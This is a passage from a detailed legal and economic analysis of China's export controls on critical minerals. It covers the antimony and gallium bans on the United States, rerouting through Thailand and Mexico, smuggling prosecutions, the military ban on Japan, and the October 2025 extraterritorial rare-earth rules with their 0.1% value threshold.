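The end-user promises under the Export Control Law do not cover later owners, but the announcement's final sentence binds them too. Suppose a Belgian trader buys Chinese antimony oxide from a wholesaler in Rotterdam and sells it to a plastics maker in Texas. The trader never promised the Chinese government anything, but the final sentence makes it liable. The announcement would not apply if the trader sold the oxide to a plastics maker in Poland.

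On the day of the announcement, CISTEC read it as a use of the 2024 Regulation's control on re-exports of Chinese-origin goods. Yang and Tong call it the first such control and emphasise that it is limited to one country. Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US* emphasises its breadth, which was unprecedented in Chinese export rules, and takes it as a sign that China was ready to escalate.

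The final sentence is hard to apply in some cases. Clause 2 requires closer review of graphite exports but does not forbid them, so it is unclear what a foreign reseller of graphite would have to do to violate it. It is also unclear how the rules apply to a US company's factory in Malaysia, because clause 2 covers exports to the United States, while the final sentence covers transfers to US organisations. Like Article 44 of the law, the final sentence makes violators legally responsible but sets no penalty.

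### Antimony through Thailand and Mexico

US imports of antimony rose sharply despite the ban. Klochko estimates that the United States imported 14,000 tonnes of antimony oxide in 2023, 24,000 in 2024 and 39,000 in 2025. This suggests that either the ban did not cut off American buyers or producers elsewhere filled the gap.

From December 2024 to April 2025, the first five months of China's export ban, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, according to Reuters' *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban* (2025). That was more than in almost the previous three years combined. Meanwhile, Thailand and Mexico joined the top three export markets for Chinese antimony, although neither had been in the top ten in 2023. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has a single smelter. The Mexican smelter reopened only in April 2025.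 Traders were most likely sending Chinese antimony through both countries, and Chinese officials have acknowledged that rerouting takes place.

Reuters traced much of the Thai trade to Thai Unipet Industries, a subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals. Thai Unipet shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer was a Texan company, Youngsun & Essen, which had imported most of its antimony trioxide from Youngsun Chemicals before the ban. The shipping records do not necessarily show where the raw material came from, and they contain no specific evidence of transshipment. Neither the Chinese parent nor the Texan buyer answered Reuters' questions.

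The evidence for gallium is more direct, though the quantities are tiny. Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, told Reuters that he obtained about 200 kilograms a month from China. Buying agents collected the metal from producers, and a shipping company sent it through another Asian country in packages labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. Parker wanted 500 kilograms a month, but the ban limited his purchases because he feared that larger shipments would attract attention.

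Rerouting accounts for only part of the American antimony supply. At the rate of those five months, Thailand and Mexico would have sent about 9,200 tonnes in a year, less than a quarter of Klochko's estimate for 2025. The rest must have come from other countries or, after China relaxed the ban in November, from China. Antimony was a poor choice for an embargo because so much of the world's supply is mined outside China.

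The Chinese controls made the metal more expensive. In Klochko's figures, the average price rose from $9.80 a pound in August 2024, when China announced that exporters would need licences, to $18.10 in December and $27.50 in June 2025, then fell to $20.30 by November. Nearly half of the increase to June had come by December, the month of the ban, so the licence requirement, which covered all destinations, probably accounted for a good deal of it.

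Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China’s Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, found a similar pattern for gallium and germanium. Prices of high-purity forms rose by more than 200%, but US industrial consumption did not shrink, and they conclude that China failed to gain lasting leverage. That conclusion is fair if China wanted to deprive American factories of the metals, but the controls were more successful if it mainly wanted to raise the factories' costs. Researchers cannot use trade data to test clause 1, because customs records do not show whether a shipment ends up with a military supplier.

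### Smuggling cases in China

In May 2025 China launched a campaign against the smuggling and transshipment of critical minerals. MOFCOM said unnamed overseas entities had "colluded with domestic lawbreakers" to evade its controls. James Hsiao, a Hong Kong partner at the law firm White & Case, told Reuters that serious cases could bring more than five years in prison. He said the authorities can prosecute a seller that fails to check properly who the end user is.

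The best-documented result is a December 2025 case in which a Shenzhen court sentenced 27 people for smuggling antimony ingots. Howe (2025), in *Chinese court sentences 27 people for smuggling antimony ingots*, reports that the main defendant, Wang Wubin, received 12 years in prison and a fine of 1 million yuan, about $142,000. The court found that Wang had conspired with smugglers overseas and organised others to buy the metal and take it out of China in February and March 2025 by hiding it or declaring it falsely. The other 26 received between four months and five years.

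The case involved more than 166 tonnes, of which customs seized more than 96, so about 70 tonnes apparently got past customs. At world prices between December 2024 and June 2025, the 166 tonnes would have been worth roughly $7 million to $10 million. Wang's fine was small compared with that, and the prison sentence is the real deterrent.

These convictions did not depend on the third-country rule in Announcement No. 46. *Shenzhen court sentences 27 for smuggling antimony ingots* (Chen, 2025) reports that Wang's offence was smuggling goods that the state prohibits from import and export. The metal had left China without a licence, which would have been illegal even if the final buyer had been Thai. A trader who bought licensed Chinese antimony in Bangkok and resold it to a buyer in Texas would test the rule. Neither Reuters' investigation nor the accounts of the Shenzhen trial describe a foreign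 company punished for such a resale. The trader would also face little risk in the United States, because US law does not stop Americans from buying the metal.

China has more power over the trader's supplier. A Chinese producer that risks prosecution for careless sales has a reason to question its customers in Thailand, and to stop supplying those whose orders suddenly multiply. Parker noticed this caution among Chinese logistics firms, which he called "very careful".

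### What the suspension leaves in force

On 9 November 2025, as part of the wider truce with Washington, China suspended clause 2 until 27 November 2026. On 24 November 2026 MOFCOM extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The official text of the original suspension, MOFCOM's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025), mentions no other part of the announcement, and the ban on US military users and uses remains in force. Chinese exporters still need a licence to send antimony, gallium or germanium to American civilian buyers, as Howe notes, but MOFCOM no longer refuses those licences in principle.

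MOFCOM did not say whether the final sentence is suspended along with clause 2, but it probably is not. The sentence provides for punishing violations of "the aforementioned provisions", in the plural, which most naturally means both clauses. *China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to Japanese Military* (2026), by the German law firm GvW, also lists the re-export ban separately from the suspended clause. A foreign trader could argue that the sentence belongs to clause 2 because it has no number of its own and comes directly after that clause, but this argument is weaker.

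On this reading the sentence survives, but a foreign company can now violate it only by supplying a US military user or use. The effect depends on the buyer:

| Resale by a foreign trader | Under the full announcement | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese germanium to a US maker of civilian optical fibre | Prohibited | Not covered |
| Chinese germanium to a US maker of army night sights | Prohibited | Prohibited |
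| Chinese-made drone engine on the control list, to the US Army | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| The same engine to a US crop-spraying company | Not covered | Not covered |

The suspension therefore does little to help the American defence industry. Clause 1 covers every dual-use item, including the four materials in clause 2, so germanium for the night sights is still banned. A trader selling to the fibre maker may also have promised its Chinese supplier not to pass the metal on, and the suspension does not release the trader from that promise.

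### The ban on Japan's military

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested in parliament that Japan's armed forces could respond in support of the United States if China attacked Taiwan. China demanded that she retract the remark, and she refused. On 6 January 2026 MOFCOM issued Announcement No. 1, which took effect at once and gave companies no time to wind down existing business (*China announces new export controls targeting Japan*, 2026).

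MOFCOM (2026) gave Takaichi's remarks as the reason for the ban on Japan. In the American case, China was responding to US export controls. MOFCOM (2026) also cited the 2024 Regulation by name, whereas Announcement No. 46 names only the Export Control Law and refers to "other relevant laws and regulations".

| | United States (No. 46) | Japan (No. 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use items for military users and uses | Prohibited | Prohibited |
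| Dual-use items for other users | No general ban | Prohibited if they could help to enhance Japan's military capabilities |
| Particular materials for all buyers | Four materials, now suspended | None |
| Foreigners who pass on Chinese goods | Liable | Liable |

The Japanese ban's wording on military capabilities could cover a large part of Japanese industry, although the ban looks milder than the US one because it singles out no materials. GvW thinks the phrase probably extends to defence contractors' factories, government-funded research at universities, and companies that integrate systems with military applications. For example, a Danish distributor might sell Chinese-made sensors to a Japanese engine plant that supplies both fishing boats and the navy. The distributor would have to judge whether the sensors could help the navy, even if the plant ordered them for the fishing-boat line.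 MOFCOM had published no guidance on the phrase when GvW wrote in January.

MOFCOM later named some of its targets. On 24 February, MOFCOM (2026) put 20 Japanese entities, including Mitsubishi Heavy Industries Shipbuilding, on its restricted list and another 20, including the carmaker Subaru, on its watchlist. On 29 June, MOFCOM (2026) added 20 more to each list, bringing the total to 80. The additions included the National Institute for Defense Studies, a research body, on the restricted list and the engineering company Mitsui E&S on the watchlist.

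MOFCOM prohibits anyone outside China from transferring Chinese-origin dual-use items to a company on the restricted list, and has ordered current dealings to stop immediately. These listings go further than the Export Control Law, whose own restricted list binds only Chinese exporters. Exporters selling from China to a company on the watchlist must meet the usual watchlist conditions and also promise in writing that the items will not enhance Japan's military capabilities.

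A foreign company that wants to supply a listed entity has no obvious way to get permission. The June listing lets "export operators" apply to MOFCOM in special circumstances, but it does not extend this option to the overseas organisations and individuals it also binds, according to the bilingual text in Sinocism's *MOFCOM Announcement No. 27 of 2026* (2026). Under the US rules, a foreign company that wants to re-export an American item to an Entity List company can apply to BIS, even if it expects a refusal.

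MOFCOM still applies the January ban to any Japanese entity whose activities involve the military, including companies on neither list. The lists therefore identify only some of the customers a foreign seller must avoid.

### Shortages in Japan

Within two weeks of the January announcement, Nomura, Tojo, Nakajima and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Japanese firm Nishimura & Asahi, noted reports that Chinese suppliers were raising the possibility of halting shipments to Japanese importers. The ban formally concerns only military-related buyers and uses, and MOFCOM insists that its measures do not affect normal trade and that law-abiding Japanese companies have nothing to worry about.

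The customs figures show how uneven the disruption was. Those below come from Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*, News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July* and China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026):

| Material | Chinese exports to Japan in 2026 |
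|---|---|
| Dysprosium and terbium, for high-performance magnets | None from January, in data reported in July |
| Molybdenum powder, for missile components | None from January, in data reported in July |
| Tungsten carbide, for machining car parts | None from February to July |
| Some gallium products | None from January to April |
| Rare-earth magnets | 111 tonnes in July, down 52.2% on a year earlier; 212 tonnes in August, down 17.1% |
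| Germanium | No significant change, in data reported in July |

Gallium exports to Japan then resumed after four months. *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) links the resumption to civilian demand, which fits MOFCOM's account of a ban limited to military uses. The tungsten figures fit that account poorly, since car plants depend on tungsten tools. China also halved its magnet exports to Japan in July, while its exports worldwide fell only 3.6%.

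The January ban cannot be the only cause of the slowdown in China's mineral exports to Japan. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) dates the slowdown to November 2025, after Takaichi's remarks, and reports that China last exported dysprosium or terbium metal to Japan in October 2025. Light rare earths, which need no Chinese export licence, continued to flow without major disruption, so officials were probably already withholding licences before MOFCOM published a formal ban. The Straits Times describes the restrictions as less severe than China's 2010 rare-earth embargo and suggests that China wanted to hurt Japan without provoking the United States.

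By midsummer, companies were mentioning the shortages in their filings, according to *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026). Some could adapt. Mitsubishi Materials, which is on the watchlist, already used recycled material for about 70% of its tungsten processing and aims to reach 100% by 2030. Dysprosium was harder to replace. Japan's imports of the raw material fell 82% in the first half of 2026, to 13 tonnes, and yttrium imports fell 74%, to 204 tonnes, according to *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (Global Times, 2026). Japanese buyers had looked to Australia, Vietnam and the United States, among others, without finding a stable supply.

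Japan was thus much less successful in finding dysprosium than the United States had been in finding antimony. The threat of Chinese liability may have discouraged some resellers, but the customs figures cannot show whether it did. A simpler explanation is that traders in third countries would have little dysprosium to spare, even if they were willing to break the ban. Antimony comes from many countries, whereas China dominates the refining of heavy rare earths and requires licences to export them anywhere.

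The known enforcement again took place where China has police powers. Japan Today reports that in May 2026 Chinese authorities detained two Japanese employees of the Fuji Electric group for allegedly trying to take rare-earth products overseas. Like the antimony cases, this accusation concerns goods leaving China, so it does not show that China can punish a resale between two other countries.

Beijing has not offered Japan the relief it gave the United States. In October 2026, after the *Financial Times* reported that Tokyo had asked Washington for help with a possible yttrium shortage, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson defended the controls as a way to prevent Japan's "remilitarization", according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

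### Where Chinese origin ends

Both bans use only the first of the three powers in Article 49, which covers items of Chinese origin. A foreign company needs to know whether the item itself is Chinese and on the control list, and whether MOFCOM's ban covers the buyer. It does not need to work out what share of a product's value is Chinese, because neither announcement sets a percentage.

The first question is difficult once somebody has processed the goods. GvW suggests that substantial processing abroad may end an item's Chinese origin. A European company that builds Chinese sensors or magnets into a complete machine can then argue that the machine is European and that the ban on Japan does not apply. GvW bases this partly on MOFCOM's answers about rare-earth magnets, in which the ministry treated motors containing them as outside the magnet control. But GvW warns that MOFCOM might take a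 stricter view if the Chinese part remains identifiable and essential to how the product works.

Announcement No. 46 does not define Chinese origin, which leaves the status of some antimony products unclear. If a Thai warehouse puts Chinese antimony oxide into new drums, the oxide is still Chinese. If a Thai factory mixes it into flame-retardant plastic, the plastic is almost certainly a Thai product. A Thai smelter that turns Chinese antimony metal into oxide falls between these cases, and its owner cannot tell from the announcement whether its exports to Texas are lawful under Chinese rules.

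The bans also bear on the dispute over whether Article 49 lets MOFCOM control sales to the whole world. Each names a single country, which fits the narrow reading that MOFCOM must name its targets. Yang and Tong read the ban against the United States that way. But Article 49 also refers to "specific" dual-use items, and MOFCOM has applied the military bans to every dual-use item on the control list. If "specific" can cover every item, it is easier to argue that "specific countries" can cover every country.

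## The October 2025 rare-earth rules

The bans on the United States and Japan concern goods made in China. On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM also claimed control over goods made elsewhere with Chinese materials or technology. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes this as a first for China. The measure, Announcement No. 61, covers rare earths, and five companion notices issued the same day cover related technology, equipment and materials. China suspended No. 61 in November 2025, before its provisions on foreign-made goods took effect, so no company has had to comply with them.

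### Rare earths in magnets and chip production

The rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals. Most are fairly common in the earth's crust, but separating them from one another can take hundreds of chemical stages, according to *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* that permanent magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value. The strongest magnets consist mainly of neodymium, iron and boron. Manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium to magnets that must keep working at high temperatures, such as those in car motors and missiles. Samarium-cobalt magnets also tolerate heat.

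Chipmakers depend on rare earths mostly through their equipment. The machines that make chips contain very precise lasers and magnets that use these elements (Afanasieva, Wu and Eastland, 2025, *The world's chip supply chain is bracing for fallout*). Some chemicals and sputtering targets used in chip plants also contain rare earths. A sputtering target is a plate of pure metal or alloy. A machine bombards it with ions, which knock off atoms that settle on a silicon wafer as a thin film.

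In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them and made 94% of sintered permanent magnets, the type in most cars and wind turbines. Its share of those magnets was about 50% in 2005. According to the IEA, China's share of refining has since fallen slightly because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia. China is itself vulnerable because the largest source of dysprosium, terbium and the other "heavy" rare earths is clay mined in Myanmar.

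### The April 2025 controls

On 4 April 2025, after the United States had raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths under Announcement No. 18 (2025): samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The controls also cover their alloys and compounds, and magnets and sputtering targets that contain them. They do not cover neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in most magnets.

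Exports of the controlled materials fell sharply in April and May. Many carmakers in the United States and Europe struggled to buy magnets, and some slowed production or temporarily closed factories, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). MOFCOM eventually granted licences and exports recovered, but in 2026 the IEA found that dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

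Sanderson concludes that the controls did little to reduce China's magnet exports over the full year, although exports of heavy rare-earth oxides fell, especially to Japan and the United States. The main problem for British companies was delay. Annual totals therefore understate the disruption, because a car factory can stop for lack of one small magnet even in a year when total shipments hardly change.

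The April controls apply when goods leave China. A foreign company that had made no promise to its supplier could resell a Chinese magnet to anyone, or build it into a motor and sell the motor. Announcement No. 61 targeted both kinds of sale.

### The three tests in Announcement No. 61

Clause 1 requires people and companies outside mainland China to obtain a MOFCOM licence before exporting certain items to any country other than China. MOFCOM's *公布对境外相关稀土物项实施出口管制的决定* (2025), the Chinese text, has an annex that divides these items into two lists:

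- **Part 1** contains 13 inputs: the seven April elements as pure metals, four alloys, and the oxides of dysprosium and terbium.
- **Part 2** contains products: samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets with dysprosium or terbium, "parts, components and assemblies" containing any of these magnets, and sputtering targets made with the seven elements.

An item needs a licence if it meets any of three tests:

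| Test | Item that needs a licence | Effective date before the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese content | Foreign-made Part 2 product in which Chinese Part 1 inputs are at least 0.1% of the value | 1 December 2025 |
| Chinese technology | Foreign-made Part 1 or Part 2 item produced with Chinese rare-earth technology | 1 December 2025 |
| Chinese origin | Part 1 or Part 2 item of Chinese origin | 9 October 2025 |

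The origin test has no minimum value, and as worded it can require a licence for a re-export when the original export needed none. MOFCOM had treated motors as outside the April control on magnets, so a Chinese factory could ship a motor with dysprosium magnets to Germany without a licence. Under No. 61 the same motor is a component containing listed magnets, so the German buyer would need a licence to sell it on to France.

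MOFCOM did not define Chinese origin, so it is unclear whether the term covers dysprosium that Chinese plants refine from Burmese clay. Part 1 lists refined metals, alloys and oxides but no ores, so MOFCOM probably regards such material as Chinese.

### How low 0.1% is

Suppose a Japanese company makes a $1,000 positioning unit for chipmaking machines and sells it to a Dutch customer. The Chinese threshold is 0.1% of the unit's value, or $1, so the company needs a licence from Beijing if the unit's magnets contain $1 of Chinese dysprosium metal. The American threshold of 25% is 250 times higher, so the same unit could contain $250 of controlled American parts without the de minimis rule bringing it under US export controls.

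The American percentage counts controlled parts of every kind, but the Chinese one counts only the 13 inputs in Part 1. The unit's neodymium, copper wire and electronics could therefore all come from China without raising the Chinese percentage.

JETRO's *中国におけるレアアース輸出管理の新たな動向* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, notes that MOFCOM has not explained how to calculate the share. The choice of price alone could decide whether a product meets the threshold. If the dysprosium in the Japanese unit costs 40 cents in China and $2 in Europe, its share is 0.04% at the Chinese price and 0.2% at the European one. BIS, by contrast, tells exporters which market's prices to use.

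The Chinese documents differ on the threshold. Clause 1 applies at "0.1% or more", while the model declaration that MOFCOM attached for companies to pass to their customers applies above 0.1%. A product containing dysprosium worth exactly 0.1% of the product's value would therefore meet the clause's threshold but not the declaration's.

### Finished goods

As a magnet moves along the supply chain into larger products, its rare earths become a smaller share of the value. In this hypothetical chain, the Chinese dysprosium is worth $1.50 throughout:

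| Foreign-made product | Price | Chinese share | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | $20 | 7.5% | Yes |
| Motor containing the magnet | $1,000 | 0.15% | Yes |
| Machine containing the motor | $50,000 | 0.003% | Unclear |

The machine appears to fall outside the rule, because its share is so small and because Part 2 covers only parts, components and assemblies, not complete machines. But the model declaration applies the percentage to "each independently usable item". That item could be the machine, since the motor does nothing until installed, or the motor, since the manufacturer sells it separately as a spare part. If it is the motor, a company could not avoid the rule by putting a controlled motor inside an expensive product. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), advises companies to trace materials closely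 enough to test each independently usable item.

The IEA estimates that tripling rare-earth prices would raise the cost of a car by just 0.1%, which implies that all the rare earths in a car make up only about 0.05% of its cost. A complete car would then fall below the Chinese threshold even if all its rare earths were Chinese and on the Part 1 list. But its electric motor could easily exceed the threshold if shipped separately to an assembly plant.

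A $100 million lithography machine for making chips would have to contain $100,000 of listed Chinese materials to reach the 0.1% threshold, but the replacement motors and other parts that the manufacturer ships to chip plants would reach it with far less. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, was preparing for delays of several weeks, a person familiar with the company told Afanasieva and colleagues.

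Finished chips are on neither list. A chip plant might use a controlled gadolinium target to coat a wafer, but the annex covers the target, not the chip. It also doesn't cover lasers with yttrium crystals or jet-engine parts with yttrium coatings, unless they contain a listed magnet. Some summaries make the rule sound broader. Afanasieva and colleagues, for example, say it covers "any material" with trace amounts of Chinese rare earths.

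### What the technology test requires

The technology test depends on the phrase 原产于中国的 ("originating in China"), which could describe either the rare earths or the technologies. Translators have read it both ways. In the Chinese text, the phrase comes before a long expression that begins with "rare earth", lists mining, smelting and separation, metal smelting, magnet manufacturing and recycling, and ends with "related technologies".

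CSET's English version, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), applies the Chinese-origin requirement to the rare earths. In this version, the notice covers items that use Chinese rare earths and that foreign producers make with these kinds of technology, wherever the technology comes from. Mayer Brown and JETRO apply the requirement to the technology instead, as does the Chinese law firm Han Kun in *中国出口管制新规要点解析* (2025). On their reading, the technology must be Chinese, but the item need not contain any Chinese material.

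The Chinese text supports the law firms' reading. MOFCOM uses the same long expression in Announcement No. 62 to name the technology it controls there, so the expression is best read as a single unit. CSET's version also needs an "and" between the rare earths and the technologies, but the Chinese sentence has none. The law firms' reading matches Article 49, which gives MOFCOM power over foreign goods made with specific Chinese technologies.

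The Chinese text and CSET's translation would treat some exports differently. A Malaysian refinery that used a Chinese separation process to turn Australian ore into dysprosium oxide would need a licence to export the oxide under the Chinese text, but not under CSET's translation. If a German company made magnets from Chinese dysprosium by its own process, CSET's translation would apply the technology test to the magnets, while the Chinese text would apply only the 0.1% test.

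CSET's translation has two smaller differences from the Chinese text. It lists one controlled target as an yttrium-cobalt alloy, where the original lists yttrium-zirconium. It also applies Chinese exporters' customs and declaration duties to the products in Part 2, while the original applies them to the inputs in Part 1.

MOFCOM left much of its test for foreign goods made with Chinese technology undefined. It set no minimum contribution for the technology and made no exception for technology that a foreign company acquired years ago. The test does not cover goods merely because a foreign factory uses Chinese furnaces or presses, although Article 49 would allow a rule based on Chinese equipment, and the American rule for Taiwanese chip plants is based on American equipment.

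### Which applications MOFCOM would refuse

Clauses 2 to 5 set out how MOFCOM would treat an application, depending on the buyer and the final use:

| Buyer or final use | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Military users outside China | Refused in principle |
| Companies on China's restricted list or watchlist, and subsidiaries they own 50% or more of | Refused in principle |
| Weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, military use or raising military potential | Refused in principle |
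| Advanced chips, and AI research with potential military uses | Case by case |
| Emergency medicine, public health emergencies and disaster relief | No licence, but a report to MOFCOM within 10 working days |

The refusals go beyond the bans on the United States and Japan because they cover the armed forces of every foreign country. They are also stricter than the 2024 Regulation, which still lets Chinese exporters sell to companies on the watchlist with a licence. Under the October rules, Subaru, which is on the watchlist, could find it hard to buy motors containing Chinese dysprosium even from a European supplier.

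The 50% rule came ten days after BIS published its Affiliates Rule, and Han Kun regards it as a direct counterpart. The Chinese version is a few words in brackets. It does not specify whether an exporter must add together the stakes of several listed companies, as BIS requires, or how to treat a chain of subsidiaries, although Han Kun believes MOFCOM can look through several layers of ownership.

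### Advanced chips and AI

Clause 4 provides for case-by-case review if the final use is one of the following:

- research on, or production of, logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 layers or more
- production of the manufacturing equipment, testing equipment or materials for such chips
- research and development of AI with potential military uses.

The nanometre figure is the chip industry's label for a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. All leading AI chips are well below 14 nanometres, as are the main processors in recent phones and laptops. The layer count applies to flash memory, which stores data, not to the faster memory beside an AI processor.

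MOFCOM did not explain what case-by-case review involves. JETRO notes that it is unclear how this differs from ordinary review, since officials would have to examine every application anyway. Han Kun expects stricter and more detailed scrutiny, and sees the clause as a response to American controls on chips for China. The clause would let MOFCOM slow deliveries to a chip plant without announcing a ban.

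The AI provision is even harder to apply. Almost any general-purpose AI model has potential military uses, and a data centre has many small motors and drives that contain magnets. Clause 3 also requires MOFCOM to refuse items that may raise military potential, so officials could place a shipment for an AI company with defence contracts under either clause.

The rules are also unclear about shipments to Taiwan. MOFCOM's term for the exporters, 境外, includes companies in Taiwan. But clause 1 covers only exports to countries and regions "outside China" (中国以外), and Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. Read literally, clause 1 might exempt a Dutch shipment to TSMC. MOFCOM probably did not intend that, because clause 4 would lose much of its effect.

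One chipmaking machine could require several licences. A Japanese magnet maker might supply a German motor company, which supplies a Dutch equipment maker, which ships a spare part to South Korea. Each of the three exports could need its own licence, because the rule applies whenever a controlled item crosses a border outside China. If MOFCOM took its full 45 working days for each licence and each company had to wait for the one before it, licensing alone would take about 27 weeks. General licences would shorten this considerably.

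### The declaration that travels with the goods

A foreign factory often cannot tell where the dysprosium in a magnet came from. Clause 7 therefore requires each seller to give the next recipient a declaration of compliance. The seller must name the item, state the percentage of its value that comes from controlled Chinese rare earths, and warn the recipient about the licence requirement. A recipient that passes on the item, or a controlled product made from it, must issue its own declaration.

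The chain starts in China, where an exporter of a Part 1 input tells customs the final destination and gives the foreign buyer a declaration with the percentage set at 100. Buyers may also demand a declaration from their suppliers. The declaration is compulsory, unlike BIS's model certificate.

The duty to pass on the declaration is broader than the duty to get a licence. MOFCOM's guide requires foreign companies to issue the declaration for "domestic transfers" as well as exports. This more naturally means sales within a company's own country, since the passage concerns companies abroad, although CSET's translation places the transfers within China. A motor maker in Stuttgart would then have to give a declaration to a customer in Munich, but would not need a licence. The IEA overstates the controls when it says they require licences for foreign-made goods "even if they are traded domestically".

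The declaration depends on sellers being honest and well informed. Afanasieva and colleagues report that it was unclear how China could track rare earths in such small quantities, and that one American chip company was rushing to find out which of its products contained them. A company that receives no declaration cannot assume its goods are free of Chinese content, because MOFCOM still expects it to check for itself.

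Applications go through MOFCOM's online licensing system, and the Chinese version of each document prevails. A foreign company may apply directly or through an agent in China, such as a company or trade association. It may also email MOFCOM to ask whether an item needs a licence.

### Whether a rule for every country fits Article 49

Announcement No. 61 applies to exports to every country except China. This conflicts with the narrow reading of Article 49, under which MOFCOM must name its targets. Covington's *China promulgates new dual use export control regulations* (2024) had already noted the article's reference to "specific" destinations. Yang and Tong, also writing before October 2025, thought the article limited controls on both Chinese and foreign-made goods to embargoed destinations and specially blacklisted parties.

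MOFCOM's account of No. 61 makes the problem worse. At a press conference on 16 October, its spokesperson, He Yongqian, said the new controls were "not targeted at any specific country or region", according to Xinhua's *China to optimize rare earth export controls, facilitate legitimate trade* (2025). She was presumably trying to reassure trading partners, but a measure aimed at no specific country needs a basis other than a power to control transfers to specific countries.

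MOFCOM could still argue that "every country except China" counts as a specification, or rely on Article 48 for Chinese-made goods. It cited the Export Control Law, the 2024 Regulation and "other laws and regulations" as its authority, without naming an article. JETRO matches the three tests to the three categories of item in Article 49 and raises no objection about destinations.

The best argument that Announcement No. 61 stays within Article 49 is that the State Council, China's cabinet, wrote the Regulation and approved the announcement. But approving a measure does not amend the Regulation, and on the more natural reading the announcement exceeds Article 49. Even so, a foreign company that challenged it would have to persuade Chinese officials that the State Council had misread its own rule, and it would be unwise to plan on that.

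MOFCOM also broadly interpreted the requirement that foreign-made goods be dual-use items. The annex treats every part containing a listed magnet as dual-use, regardless of its performance or military value. The rule doesn't cover a washing machine, but it could cover the machine's motor if the magnets contain dysprosium. Mayer Brown criticises the controls for covering a wide range of commercial goods without reference to their national security uses.

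### The companion notices

MOFCOM issued five other notices on 9 October, four of them jointly with customs. Han Kun summarises them:

| Notice | Subject | Effective date before the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| No. 55 | Synthetic diamond powder, diamond saws and other superhard materials | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 56 | Equipment and raw materials for producing rare earths and magnets | 8 November 2025 |
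| No. 57 | Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 58 | High-performance lithium batteries, cathode materials and graphite anodes | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 62 | Rare-earth technology | 9 October 2025 |

No. 57 brought the number of controlled rare earths to twelve. The IEA considers holmium the most significant addition, because many magnet makers had been using it since April to replace the elements already controlled. But MOFCOM did not add the five new elements to the annex of No. 61. A foreign magnet containing Chinese holmium but no dysprosium or terbium would therefore fall outside the 0.1% test.

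No. 56 covers machines such as kilns for roasting ore and tanks for separating rare earths, and specifies some of them by size and capacity. Such equipment is hard to find outside China. For one key process, which spreads dysprosium or terbium along the grain boundaries of a magnet, the IEA knows of only one non-Chinese equipment supplier, whose machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

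No. 62 matters most in the long term because it concerns other countries' ability to build their own industry. MOFCOM's *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025) requires a licence to export technology for mining, separating, smelting and recycling rare earths or for making magnets. It also covers the know-how for assembling, adjusting, maintaining, repairing and upgrading the production lines. The notice allows exports under licence, although Han Kun describes the technology as prohibited from export.

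MOFCOM defines export broadly. It includes sending a design abroad, giving one to a foreigner inside China, licensing a patent, investing, joint research, consulting and employment. Like the Export Control Law, the notice applies to Chinese citizens and companies abroad. It also applies to everyone in China, whatever their nationality. A Chinese engineer who took a job at a magnet plant in Estonia could violate it by applying what he had learned in China.

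Two catch-all provisions broaden the notice. Under the first, an exporter needs a licence even for uncontrolled goods and services if it knows they will substantially help rare-earth production abroad. For example, a Chinese supplier of ordinary pumps would need a licence if it knew its customer was building a rare-earth refinery in Malaysia. Under the second, Chinese citizens and companies may not give rare-earth production abroad "any substantial help or support" without permission. Banks, shippers and brokers must ask clients whether a deal falls under the notice.

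The notice exempts technology in the public domain, basic research and the information needed for an ordinary patent application. However, it penalises anyone who publishes controlled technology without a licence, so exporters cannot lawfully avoid the controls by publishing the technology first. No. 61 contains no similar exemption, so it is unclear whether its technology test would cover a foreign company that uses a publicly known Chinese process.

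Notice No. 62 restricts technology that is still in Chinese hands, while the technology test in Notice No. 61 covers goods made with technology that has already left China. A foreign refinery that used no Chinese ore could still need Beijing's permission to export its products if it had learned to refine from Chinese engineers.

### MOFCOM's case for the rules and the objections abroad

MOFCOM presented the controls as a response to diversion. In its statement of 9 October, published in English as CLS Fintech's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025), it accused unnamed foreigners of passing Chinese rare earths to military users, "either directly or after processing", and others of illegally acquiring Chinese technology and using it to supply the same users. MOFCOM called the scope of the rules limited, promised licences for applications that met the requirements,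 and pointed to the transition period before 1 December.

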